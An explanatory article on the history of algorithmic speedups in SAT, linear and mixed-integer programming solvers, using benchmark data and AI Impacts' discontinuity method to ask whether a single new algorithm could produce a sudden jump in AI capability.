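# Sudden algorithmic gains on hard search problems and forecasts of AI progress

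## Hard search problems, speedups and what counts as a jump

Algorithmic progress is improvement in computing that comes from better methods, which give better performance on the same hardware or the same performance with less computation. In AI, it works alongside faster chips, larger budgets and more data. Unlike a new chip, which has to be manufactured, a new algorithm can run on existing computers as soon as someone has written it down. Some forecasts of AI therefore allow for a steep rise in capability with no new hardware. This raises the questions of whether one new algorithm could make AI much more capable overnight, and what forecasters should expect based on the history of algorithms.

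### Where the question came from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later disagreed about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. They debated the question in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011.

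In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to reduce the dispute to the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its present ability to develop better algorithms or more computing power. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. Below one, the reaction dies out. Slightly above one, it grows at a pace people can follow, and far above one, it explodes. Yudkowsky expected the explosion, despite the argument that most search spaces are too vast for such returns to last. Yudkowsky also asked whether early growth would be smooth or "jerky". If it is smooth, people have less reason to fear a promising system that is currently improving slowly.

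Nobody could measure those returns in 2013, since no AI system was doing much AI research. The history of ordinary algorithms was the nearest substitute, but the evidence there was thin. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a 2010 claim by advisers to the US president that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded even the dramatic performance gains due to increased processor speed". That claim describes the total gain, but not how it accumulated over time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) asked how fast algorithms improve and whether they do so smoothly or in lumps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published both reports, announced the survey as a contribution to Yudkowsky's question. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) later looked for sudden advances in technology of any kind, again to judge whether AI is likely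 to have one.

### Search problems, and what makes them hard

Much of this record concerns search problems, whose proposed answers are easy to check but may be hard to find. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula, find values of true or false for its variables that make the whole formula true, or report that none exist. Here is a small one, adapted from Dasgupta, Papadimitriou and Vazirani's textbook chapter *NP-complete problems*:

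(x or y or z) and (x or not y) and (y or not z) and (z or not x) and (not x or not y or not z)

If all three variables are true, the first four brackets hold and the last one fails. Every other choice fails too. The second bracket requires x to be true if y is, the third requires y to be true if z is, and the fourth requires z to be true if x is, so all three variables must share one value. The first bracket rules out "all false" and the last rules out "all true". Without the last bracket, "all true" would be a solution, and anyone could confirm it in a few seconds.

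This formula is an instance of SAT, meaning one specific input to the problem. It has three variables, so there are only eight possible assignments, few enough to try them all. A formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, so each additional variable doubles the work of trying them all. Checking a single assignment is quick even for a long formula, because it takes one pass through the brackets.

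Computer scientists describe such growth with an asymptotic bound, which states how running time increases as inputs become arbitrarily large, ignoring constant factors. Algorithms that take 3n² and 500n² steps therefore have the same bound. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference between polynomial and exponential time with a 2^n algorithm for SAT. They calculate that in one hour it could have handled 25 variables on the computers of 1975, 31 on those of 1985 and 38 on those of 1995. Each additional variable required a year and a half of improvement in chip speed. Over the same period, the instance size that an n² algorithm could handle would have grown roughly tenfold every decade.

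NP is the class of all search problems, meaning problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. P is the class of search problems that some algorithm can also solve in polynomial time. Most researchers think the two classes differ, though this is notoriously difficult to prove. The hard problems are connected by reductions, which quickly translate any instance of one problem into an instance of another and translate the answer back. Every problem in NP reduces to SAT, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for all of them. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. If it is also a search problem, it is NP-complete. Finding a delivery route shorter than 100 kilometres is NP-complete. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard but does not fit the definition of a search problem, because nobody knows a quick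 way to check that a given route is the shortest.

These classifications concern the worst case, the hardest instance of each size. A problem is outside P if every algorithm for it is slow on some inputs, even if those inputs are rare or never arise in practice.

### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

People use the word "breakthrough" for a better asymptotic bound, for a program that runs faster on the instances its users have, and for a new ability, meaning something that nobody could previously do at an acceptable price. Forecasts of sudden AI progress are about abilities, but most of the measurements are of speed, and the most celebrated theorems are about bounds. Evidence of one kind often has no connection to the others, and without one it doesn't support a forecast about them.

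A better bound on an algorithm's running time may not speed up any real computation. Vardi (2010), in *On P, NP, and Computational Complexity*, pointed out that even a proof that P equals NP might have little practical effect, since the running time could be a polynomial as large as (10n)^1000. With ten variables, such an algorithm would take 10^2000 steps, while trying every assignment takes 1,024. It would become faster only at around 17,400 variables, where both methods would need more than 10^5000 steps. The ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, the problem of optimizing a linear objective under linear constraints. Yet *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation has performed satisfactorily in practice, and that researchers got astonishing results by replacing it with a version of an older method that lacks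 the polynomial guarantee.

The most extreme example came in October 2026, when Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that limits how fast any algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with at most three entries per bracket) can be. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at almost the same time. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

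Theoretical work can still lead to practical gains later and indirectly. In *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, Wright (2025) credits the search for polynomial-time linear programming algorithms with eventually leading to interior-point methods, which matter a great deal for large problems today. A forecaster who dismissed the ellipsoid method as useless would have been right about the method but missed the later gains from the research around it.

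Programs also get faster without any new theorem about the worst case. Vardi noted in 2010 that SAT solvers (general programs that accept any formula and search for an answer) routinely handled industrial instances with over a million variables, while no solver could handle some instances with only a few hundred. Fortnow wrote in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021) that theorists had made little progress on P vs. NP in a dozen years, but that computing had changed dramatically and was heading towards solving many of the toughest NP-complete problems in practice.

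Whether a speedup creates a new ability depends on how running time grows with problem size and on what users need. If a program that solves SAT by trying every assignment becomes 50 times faster, it can handle only five or six more variables in the same time, which few users would notice. With the same speedup, a program whose running time grows as n² can handle instances seven times as large. A weather model that takes 30 hours to compute tomorrow's weather finishes too late to be useful as a forecast, so a tenfold speedup to three hours makes it useful. Another tenfold speedup, to 18 minutes, is welcome but changes much less.

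New abilities can also appear without a measured speedup, because there was no earlier method to speed up. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown tracked how much computation it took to reach the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They acknowledge that they could measure progress on a capability only after somebody had demonstrated it. Such measurements therefore begin after the ability first appears, which is the event a forecaster of abilities would most like to predict.

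### From speedups to rates, and from steps to years

Reports of algorithmic progress usually give a total, such as "50 times faster over 20 years". A total gain of S over T years is equivalent to multiplying speed by S^(1/T) each year. For S = 50 and T = 20, that is about 1.22, or 22% a year, which doubles speed every 3.5 years.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new solvers for linear programming and for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), the NP-hard version in which some variables must be whole numbers. On average, the algorithms became about nine times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for MILP, while computer hardware became about 20 times faster.

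Once we know the earlier rate, we can measure any single step in years of progress. At 22% a year, a tenfold gain takes about 12 years, so an algorithm that delivered it in one step would bring about 12 years of progress. The table applies the same arithmetic to all three averages that Koch and colleagues found.

| Gain over 20 years | Annual rate | Doubling time | Years in a tenfold step | Step equal to 100 years |
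|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (linear programming) | 12% | 6.3 years | 21 | 59,000-fold |
| 20-fold (hardware) | 16% | 4.6 years | 15 | 3.2 million-fold |
| 50-fold (MILP) | 22% | 3.5 years | 12 | 310 million-fold |

A tenfold speedup equals nearly twice as many years of progress at the field's usual rate in linear programming as in MILP. A single advance stands out less in a field that has been improving faster. In a field whose algorithms doubled in speed every year, a tenfold speedup would equal just over three years of progress.

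AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* turns this idea into a definition. Its researchers calculate how many years of progress at the earlier rate a new record represents, then subtract the years since the previous record. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. More than ten years counts as a moderate or "substantial" jump, and a hundred or more as a large one. Because of the subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once is back on trend and has not jumped. The subtraction can also decide marginal cases. The tenfold MILP step would exceed the ten-year threshold if it came one year after the last measurement, but would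 fall just short if it came two years after.

The number of years of progress a jump represents depends heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Suppose that speed in the MILP record had climbed in a straight line from 1 to 50 over the 20 years, instead of by a constant percentage. A step from 50 to 500 would then represent about 184 years of progress instead of 12, making a moderate jump a very large one. When the trend's shape is ambiguous, AI Impacts tend to assume constant percentage growth, which suits most data on speed and makes jumps look smaller. They also call a jump "robust" only if it clearly breaks with an established trend, since a surprising point on a sparse or erratic curve may just reflect a poor guess about the curve.

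Some records cannot show a jump. Comparing solvers from 2001 with solvers from 2020 gives only an average rate, which would be the same if the whole 50-fold gain had come all at once in 2009. Averaging over many instances also hides jumps. If a new trick makes five of a benchmark's 100 instances run 1,000 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the geometric mean of the speedups, which is the usual summary, rises by only 41%. Someone who needed to solve one of those five instances would see an abrupt change, but the published curve would show only a year of good progress. Hernandez and Brown say this kind of pooling is part of why progress in linear programming looks so smooth.

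Converting an advance into years of progress also leaves out how much the advance matters. It measures how unusual the advance is compared with its field's past progress, which may have been slow in the terms that users care about. For example, if a program that tries every assignment of a SAT formula gained twelve years of progress at the MILP rate in one day, it could handle three more variables.

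## Linear and mixed-integer programming solvers

The averages in the last table show how much solvers for linear programming (LP) and MILP have improved, but not whether they improved steadily or in jumps. Companies have sold these solvers in numbered releases since the 1980s, so researchers can rerun old releases on newer machines and compare them one by one.

### How a solver works

Suppose a workshop has 24 hours of labor and six sheets of plywood. A desk takes six hours and one sheet, and earns $500. A bookcase takes four hours and two sheets, and earns $400. For x desks and y bookcases, with profit in hundreds of dollars, the problem is to

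maximize 5x + 4y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, because the profit and the limits are all sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. The plans within the limits form a polygon, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. Here that corner is x = 3, y = 1.5, with a profit of 21. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges until no neighboring corner is better. Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the polygon instead.

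Half a bookcase can't be sold, so x and y must be whole numbers, which makes the problem an MILP. Rounding the fractional solution doesn't give the best plan. Rounding up to three desks and two bookcases would take 26 hours of labor, which is more than is available. Rounding down to three desks and one bookcase earns 19, but four desks and no bookcases earn 20, the maximum.

Most solvers find such answers by branch and bound. They first solve the relaxation, which is the same problem without the whole-number requirement. No whole-number plan can beat the relaxation's profit of 21. Since y can't be 1.5, the solver branches into two smaller problems, one with y ≤ 1 and one with y ≥ 2. With y ≥ 2, the relaxation gives two desks and two bookcases, worth 18. With y ≤ 1, it gives 3⅓ desks and one bookcase, worth 20⅔, so the solver branches again on x. With x ≤ 3 the best profit is 19, and with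 x ≥ 4 it is 20.

Bounding lets the solver avoid trying every plan. Once it has a plan worth 20, it can discard any branch whose relaxation is worth 20 or less, without examining the plans inside it. This saves almost no work in this example, but a problem with 1,000 yes-or-no variables has 2^1000 combinations, and a solver can finish only if it discards nearly all of them in large blocks.

Cutting planes reduce the need to branch. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies but the relaxed optimum violates. In the example, adding one eighth of the labor constraint to one quarter of the plywood constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y must be a whole number, it can't exceed 4. If the solver adds x + y ≤ 4, the optimum of the relaxation becomes four desks and no bookcases, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

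Solvers also use presolve, which simplifies a problem before the search starts. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes a customer's model with only 51 variables on which branch and bound made no progress in 1.4 days and 32 million branches. The difficulty reduces to maximizing x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y can be any integers. Branching never finishes, because one variable can always increase while the other decreases. Dividing the constraint by 2 and rounding down the right side gives x + y ≤ 0, which solves the problem immediately.

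Finally, the solver uses heuristics to look for a decent plan quickly. At the start, rounding 1.5 bookcases down to one gives a plan worth 19. Having a good plan early lets the solver discard more branches.

Together, these parts can greatly reduce solving time. On a supply-chain scheduling problem from the same slides, a 1997 solver took 3,466 seconds and 489,870 branches. A 2007 release of the same product added 215 cutting planes and finished in 0.63 seconds, after 12 branches. The problem was a simplified version that the analysts had used because they couldn't get good solutions to the full one. The newer solver could handle the full problem in about 100 seconds, and its schedule was 20% better.

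### Old and new solvers on the same computer

Koch and colleagues separated algorithmic gains from hardware gains by running solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern desktop. The old group was CPLEX 7, Xpress 14 and, for linear programs only, Mosek 3. The new group had later versions of all three, plus Gurobi and, for linear programs only, COPT. For each instance they used the fastest time in each group, which assumes that the user always picks the best solver. They measured hardware gains separately by running CPLEX 7 on the desktop and on an 870 MHz Pentium III. On 33 linear programs, the desktop was 21 times faster on average, with a range from 16 to 47.

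The MILP instances came from three editions of MIPLIB, the field's public collection of test problems. Koch and colleagues left out instances that the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours and those that were too quick to time. The old solvers finished only 105 of the remaining 339 within 24 hours, and the 50-fold average gain covers only those 105. The 9-fold gain for linear programs covers the 56 of 60 that both the old and new solvers finished.

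Together with the gain from hardware, the totals come to about 180-fold for LP and 1,000-fold for MILP, or 30% and 41% a year.

The speedup on individual problems was rarely close to the average. On one MILP instance the old and new solvers took about the same time, while on others the time fell from as much as 6,000 seconds to under one. The averages also leave out the most important change, which was on the 149 of 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark instances that no old solver solved within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically took 104 seconds on these.

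The average can't soundly include those 149, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. One common approach counts an unfinished run as taking exactly the time limit. On MIPLIB 2017, this gives a 37-fold gain with a one-hour limit and a 335-fold gain with a 24-hour limit. If each unfinished run counts as 100 times the 24-hour limit, the gain becomes 8,125-fold. A forecaster who sees a very large speedup should check how the researchers counted unfinished runs.

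The old solvers needed between two and 24 hours on only 14 instances, so most problems they couldn't solve in two hours were still unsolved after a day. Koch and colleagues conclude that when an unsolvable instance becomes solvable, the reason is almost always better algorithms. After that, both algorithms and hardware reduce the solving time until the instance counts as easy.

Their figures are biased in both directions. Developers had tuned the newer solvers on MIPLIB problems, which makes their gain look larger. The new solvers could also use eight processor threads while the old ones mostly used one, so some of the "algorithmic" gain comes from software that exploits parallel hardware. But the figures leave out instances that only the new solvers could finish, which makes the gain look smaller.

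### The 43,000-fold speedup

The best-known figure in this field is much larger, a speedup of about 43,000 times from better algorithms. It comes from the Berlin optimization expert Martin Grötschel, and advisers to the US president used it as their main example when they wrote in 2010 that algorithms had outpaced processors. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in that improvement, and better algorithms accounted for the rest.

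The timings match an experiment by Robert Bixby, the mathematician who co-founded CPLEX and later Gurobi. On November 13, 2002, Bixby started running the first release of CPLEX, from 1988, on a linear program with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. According to his slides, the run took 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 release took 1.5 hours and the 2003 release took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the first. The "82 years" is roughly how long the 29.8-day run would take on a computer 1,000 times slower.

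This measurement was real, but it covered only one model. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) puts the average algorithmic gain in linear programming from 1988 to 2004 at about 3,300-fold, one-thirteenth of the gain on that model. Large models gained the most in those years. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bixby, which found that LP solvers became only 2.3 times faster on average between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 times faster on models with over 500,000 rows. The production-planning model was close to that size. The solver used as the starting point may also have been weak for its time, since CPLEX grew out of a program that Bixby had begun writing for teaching in 1983.

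The 43,500-fold gain also did not require a new kind of algorithm. In an earlier version of the slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015), Bixby labels this example "Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm!" If that label applies to all three runs, the whole gain came from better ways of carrying out a method from 1947.

### Jumps between releases

In late 2007 Bixby ran a test that could reveal sudden gains between releases of CPLEX. It covered twelve releases, from the first with MILP in 1991 to version 11, on 1,892 real-world models and identical machines. Each run was limited to 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive releases, Bixby calculated the average speedup on the models that at least one of the two could solve.

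Nearly every release was a clear improvement, and two stood out. Version 3.0, in 1994, was nearly 5.5 times faster than the release before it. Version 6.5, in 1998, was more than ten times faster than version 6.0.

Bixby attributes the 1994 gain to the dual simplex method reaching maturity. This method starts from a solution that violates some constraints and repairs the violations. It is well suited to branch and bound, where each branch adds a constraint to a problem the solver has just solved. Carlton Lemke proposed the method in 1954, but for decades solvers used it for little besides branch and bound. In *Linear Programming* (2022), Bixby writes that this changed because of an airline problem on which CPLEX ran for seven hours in 1987, on a Cray supercomputer, without finding even a feasible plan. After several attempts, the developers combined the dual simplex method with "steepest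 edge", a more careful rule for choosing each step. In a later comparison on the same problem, the ordinary simplex method took 27,765 seconds and the new combination took 273 seconds.

The 1998 gain came from implementing existing research. Researchers had published about thirty years of work on MILP, but Bixby writes that commercial solvers had adopted virtually none of it. In the 1980s, two groups added cutting planes and presolve to commercial solvers and solved real problems that had seemed intractable, yet the companies kept selling solvers whose basic MILP methods dated from the 1970s. For version 6.5, the CPLEX team set out to implement as many of the published ideas as possible.

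Bixby doesn't divide the tenfold gain among individual ideas, so it is hard to say how much came from old theory, but some of the oldest ideas were certainly important. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2007 test in which Bixby and the solver developer Edward Rothberg turned off one type of cutting plane at a time. Removing the oldest type, which Ralph Gomory had published in 1960, reduced performance the most.

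CPLEX 6.5, released in 1998, was not a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition, which requires at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Two releases had made CPLEX about 17 times faster between 1991 and 1994, so its speed had grown by at least 50% a year before version 6.5. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals less than six years of progress. The result would be different if we could separate the MILP methods from the LP solver they use, because those methods had barely changed in two decades and a tenfold gain over a nearly flat trend would count as a very large jump.

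Users had good reason to see the jump in solver performance as a breakthrough. Bixby says that, arguably for the first time, they could solve a significant share of difficult real-world MILPs with an off-the-shelf solver at its default settings. Bixby thinks the leading researchers would have said beforehand that this was impossible. If so, the experts failed to foresee a jump that relied on their own published work. For AI, this suggests asking how many proven ideas the leading systems have yet to adopt, as well as how fast researchers are finding new ones.

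The 1998 release combined many ideas that had accumulated over decades, so it is weaker evidence that one new algorithm can transform a field. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise states that no single technique explains the gains across the whole record.

### Why the growth rates disagree

Multiplying the gains between the twelve successive releases gives a total of about 29,500, which is often quoted as the speedup of MILP solvers. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi instead compared the first and last releases directly, with the same time limit, and found an average speedup of 67.9.

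Both numbers are calculated correctly. Version 1.2 could solve only 15% of the models in Lodi's test, against 67% for version 11. A direct comparison counts a model that would have taken the old version a century as taking 30,000 seconds, the time limit, so it greatly understates the speedup. Multiplying the gains between releases avoids most of this problem, because neighboring releases can solve many of the same models. But the set of models changes at each step, with harder ones added as solvers improve. The product therefore combines gains on different problems, and may not match the speedup on any particular model.

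The table gives annual rates for the main measurements of algorithms alone, calculated from the totals and the years between the first and last releases.

| Measurement | Period | Total gain | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP, average for CPLEX (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold | 66% |
| LP, best old and new solvers (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 12% |
| MILP, CPLEX gains multiplied together (Bixby) | 1991–2007 | 29,530-fold | 90% |
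| MILP, first and last CPLEX compared directly (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 68-fold | 30% |
| MILP, Gurobi gains multiplied together (Bixby) | 2009–2017 | 43-fold | 60% |
| MILP, best old and new solvers (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 22% |

Estimates of the gain can differ even for the same two versions of a solver. Bixby put the improvement from Gurobi 1.0 to Gurobi 5.0 at 16.2-fold in 2012, 12.8-fold in 2015 and 9.3-fold in 2017. The difference presumably comes from the test models or the way Bixby ran them. Hernandez and Brown, who review this record in their work on neural networks, point out that Bixby headed Gurobi at the time and had an incentive to show large gains. They add that the time limit understates the gains by making old solvers look better than they were.

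For forecasting, the 22% from Koch and colleagues is the safest figure for problems that people could already solve, but it is too low for problems at the edge of what was possible. Between 1997 and 2002, CPLEX became about 12 times faster on average across 758 MILPs, but 528 times faster on those that had taken the older version more than 27 hours.

### LP stalls, then turns to GPUs

Linear programming shows how unreliable a growth rate can be over longer periods. In the mid-1980s, many practitioners thought LP software had progressed about as far as it could. But Narendra Karmarkar published a practical interior-point method in 1984, and competition between it and the simplex method helped produce the 3,300-fold gain. The rapid progress also ended unexpectedly. In 2012, Bixby wrote that standard LP algorithms had seen "essentially no improvements" since 2004. In the 2022 slides, he extends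 the standstill to about 2015 and reports that simplex methods then became about three times faster on large models over seven years, or 17% a year.

Extending the 66% trend from 2004 would have predicted a roughly 260-fold gain by 2015. Koch and colleagues' 9-fold gain since 2001 is consistent with slower progress. They note that a given algorithm in a given solver often hadn't become any faster, although the best available choice had.

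The newest gains come from running first-order methods on graphics processors (GPUs). Simplex and interior-point methods repeatedly solve systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero, a task GPUs handle poorly. First-order methods avoid solving such systems and instead take many steps that each require little computation. Each step consists mainly of multiplying the constraint matrix by a vector, and a GPU can divide that work among thousands of cores. As late as 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MILP solver that used GPUs.

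Huang and colleagues describe cuPDLP, a first-order solver for GPUs, and its faster successor cuPDLP-C, which has clear advantages over the older methods on extremely large linear programs. GPU solvers are less precise, generally allowing errors of around one part in 10,000, which may be good enough for a rough production plan but not for every use. Because the gain depends on GPUs, it only partly counts as progress that needs no new hardware. But GPUs were already widespread for other reasons, and people who owned one could benefit as soon as the software appeared.

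MILP has gained much less from GPUs. A GPU works best when its cores all carry out the same instruction, but different branches can require very different computations. Solvers also depend on reusing the solution of one branch to start the next. Bixby explains that this requires an exact corner of the feasible region, which interior-point methods don't supply without an extra step. Approximate solutions from first-order methods have the same disadvantage.

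New companies have caught up with the established ones. Cardinal Operations, a Chinese company, released COPT for linear programming in 2019 and added MILP in 2021. By the time of Huang and colleagues' survey, COPT and two Huawei solvers, OptVerse and TAYLOR, held the top three places on a public ranking of solvers on MIPLIB 2017, maintained by Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University. The ranking covers only the solvers that take part, and Alibaba's MindOpt withdrew in December 2024. Still, a new team could reach the top group in a few years, so the established companies' decades of experience gave them only a limited lead.

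The MIPLIB 2017 benchmark has few unsolved problems left. According to *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023), CPLEX solved 232 of the 240 problems after an automatic tuner chose its settings. The solvers of 2001 could solve at most 91. Further gains on this set will therefore mostly be in speed, and evidence of new abilities will have to come from harder problems. Koch and colleagues also found that each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller share of instances than the last, though every release they studied still brought significant improvements.

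## Boolean satisfiability solvers

SAT solvers have a more public history than MILP solvers. Developers have entered them in public competitions almost every year since 2002, and most of the winning programs and test formulas are still available. Researchers can therefore rerun three decades of solvers on one machine and see when the gains occurred.

### How a SAT solver works

A SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one true entry. Until the late 1990s, the main method for solving these formulas was DPLL, which Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland developed in the early 1960s. A DPLL solver guesses a value for one variable and then applies unit propagation, which makes the last entry in a clause true if all the others are false. If every entry in a clause is false, the solver goes back to its latest guess and tries the opposite value.

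The three-variable formula from the introduction shows how much work this saves:

(x or y or z) and (x or not y) and (y or not z) and (z or not x) and (not x or not y or not z)

If the solver sets x to true, the fourth clause forces z to be true, the third then forces y to be true, and the fifth fails. If it sets x to false, the second clause forces y to be false, the third then forces z to be false, and the first fails. The solver has ruled out all eight assignments by trying both values of x.

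The weakness of DPLL is that it keeps no record of why a guess failed. Suppose a long formula includes these three clauses:

(not a or not d or e) and (not a or not d or f) and (not e or not f)

The solver guesses that a, b, c and d are true, in that order. The first clause then forces e to be true, the second forces f to be true, and the third fails. DPLL changes d to false and continues. But if it later changes its guess for b or c, it may try d as true again and hit the same failure, even though b and c didn't contribute to it. With 20 irrelevant guesses between a and d instead of two, it could repeat the failure about a million times.

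Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) finds the cause of the failure and adds it to the formula. The solver starts from the clause that failed, (not e or not f), and works backwards. The second clause had forced f to be true, so the solver combines those two clauses. If f is true, e must be false, and if f is false, a or d must be false. Either way, (not a or not d or not e) holds. The first clause had forced e to be true, and combining it with this result removes e in the same way, which leaves the learned clause:

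(not a or not d)

The solver stops here because d is the only remaining variable that got its value at or after the latest guess. The new clause follows from the original ones, so adding it removes no solutions. The solver jumps back past c and b to the point where it had guessed only a. There the new clause immediately forces d to be false, so the same failure can't happen again, whatever values b and c take.

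If the solver reaches a failure that doesn't depend on any guess, the formula has no solution. The learned clauses then form a proof that a separate program can check, and the competitions have required such proofs since 2013. CDCL can still take exponential time on some formulas, though most formulas from industry are far easier than the worst case.

### From GRASP to Kissat

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this kind of clause learning in a solver called GRASP in 1996. For each guess, GRASP chose the value that would satisfy the most clauses, which was slow to work out. Chaff, released in 2001, made guessing and propagation much faster. It gave priority to variables that had appeared in recent conflicts, and it watched only two entries in each clause, because a clause can't force a value while two of its entries could still be true.

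MiniSat followed in 2003. It shortened the learned clauses and implemented the method in compact, readable code that many later developers built on. In 2005 a combination of MiniSat and SatELite won the competition by a wide margin. SatELite simplified the formula before the search started, mainly by eliminating variables. To eliminate x, it combines every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x", just as CDCL combines clauses after a conflict. It keeps the result only if the formula doesn't get longer.

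From 2009, solvers also simplified the formula during the search, a technique called inprocessing. Developers later added rules for discarding useless learned clauses, as well as separate search modes for formulas with and without solutions. In 2019 and 2020, CaDiCaL and its leaner successor Kissat combined CDCL with local search, which takes a complete assignment and tries to repair it.

Biere, Fleury and colleagues collected these solvers for *The SAT Museum* (2023) and repaired them to run on modern systems. Some of the code had survived only on its developers' old computers. They gave each solver 5,000 seconds per instance on the same 2016 processors. The table shows their largest test, which used 5,355 instances from past competitions and comes from their *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (2024).

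| Solver | Year | Main addition | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 | 1992 | DPLL | 831 |
| POSIT | 1995 | DPLL | 865 |
| GRASP | 1997 | Clause learning | 795 |
| Chaff | 2001 | Cheaper propagation and guessing | 1,715 |
| BerkMin | 2003 | Better guessing | 2,142 |
| SatELite with MiniSat | 2005 | Simplification before the search | 2,598 |
| MiniSat 2 | 2008 | Both parts in one program | 3,027 |
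| PrecoSAT | 2009 | Simplification during the search | 3,004 |
| Lingeling | 2014 | Advanced inprocessing | 3,470 |
| MapleSAT series | 2016 | Separate search modes | 3,570 |
| MapleSAT series | 2018 | New backtracking rule | 3,640 |
| Kissat | 2020 | Local search, faster code | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB | 2021 | More stable guessing | 3,953 |

GRASP introduced clause learning, which every later solver in the table relies on, yet it solved fewer instances than the DPLL solvers before it. PrecoSAT, the first winner with inprocessing, did slightly worse than MiniSat 2. In both cases the large gain came several years later, after other developers had reduced the computation the technique needed. A forecaster who judged clause learning by GRASP's results on these instances would have missed its importance.

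### Was clause learning a jump?

The rate of progress before Chaff is hard to establish because the only evidence is that POSIT solved 34 more instances than Boehm1 had three years earlier, a gain of about 11 a year. Chaff solved 850 more than POSIT. At 11 a year, that is 75 years of progress, and subtracting the six years between the two solvers leaves a discontinuity of 69 years. If we assume constant percentage growth instead, the discontinuity is about 45 years. Chaff is a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition under either assumption.

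It isn't a robust one, though. Two programs are a weak basis for a trend, and 1,178 of POSIT's runs ended with neither an answer nor a timeout, so DPLL solvers may have been improving faster than the table suggests. The results also depend heavily on the choice of instances. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) gives separate results for each competition. On the 100 instances from 2002, Chaff solved 32 and POSIT solved seven. On the 400 from 2021, Chaff solved 51, while Boehm1, a DPLL solver from 1992, solved 57.

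There is better evidence that the method itself made a large difference. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver in the same plain style, without special tricks for the hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both on 200 instances on a 2019 computer. The DPLL solver solved four and the CDCL solver 98. Simplifying the formulas first, a technique that came after DPLL, raised the totals to 45 and 104, which removed a good part of CDCL's advantage. The instances probably also favor CDCL, because they came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, when it was already dominant.

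### The Time Leap Challenge

Fichte and colleagues tested Knuth's solvers as a side experiment. Their main experiment compared old solvers on new hardware with new solvers on old hardware. The old solvers were GRASP, zChaff (an early version of Chaff) and siege (2003), and they ran on a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon processor. The new solvers were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019), and they ran on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of the 200 instances.

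On the hardware team, siege solved 93 instances, GRASP 76 and zChaff 71. On the software team, Glucose solved 106, CaDiCaL 98 and MapleSat19 77. Fichte and colleagues also ran each team's solvers on the other team's computer. In the table, the first number is the average number of instances the three solvers solved, and the number in brackets is how many at least one of them solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
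|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 (87) | 80 (124) |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 (124) | 191 (198) |

Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The software team did better on average, but both teams solved 124 instances when each could use its best solver for every instance, so "about as much" would be a safer conclusion. Koch and colleagues found roughly the same for MILP.

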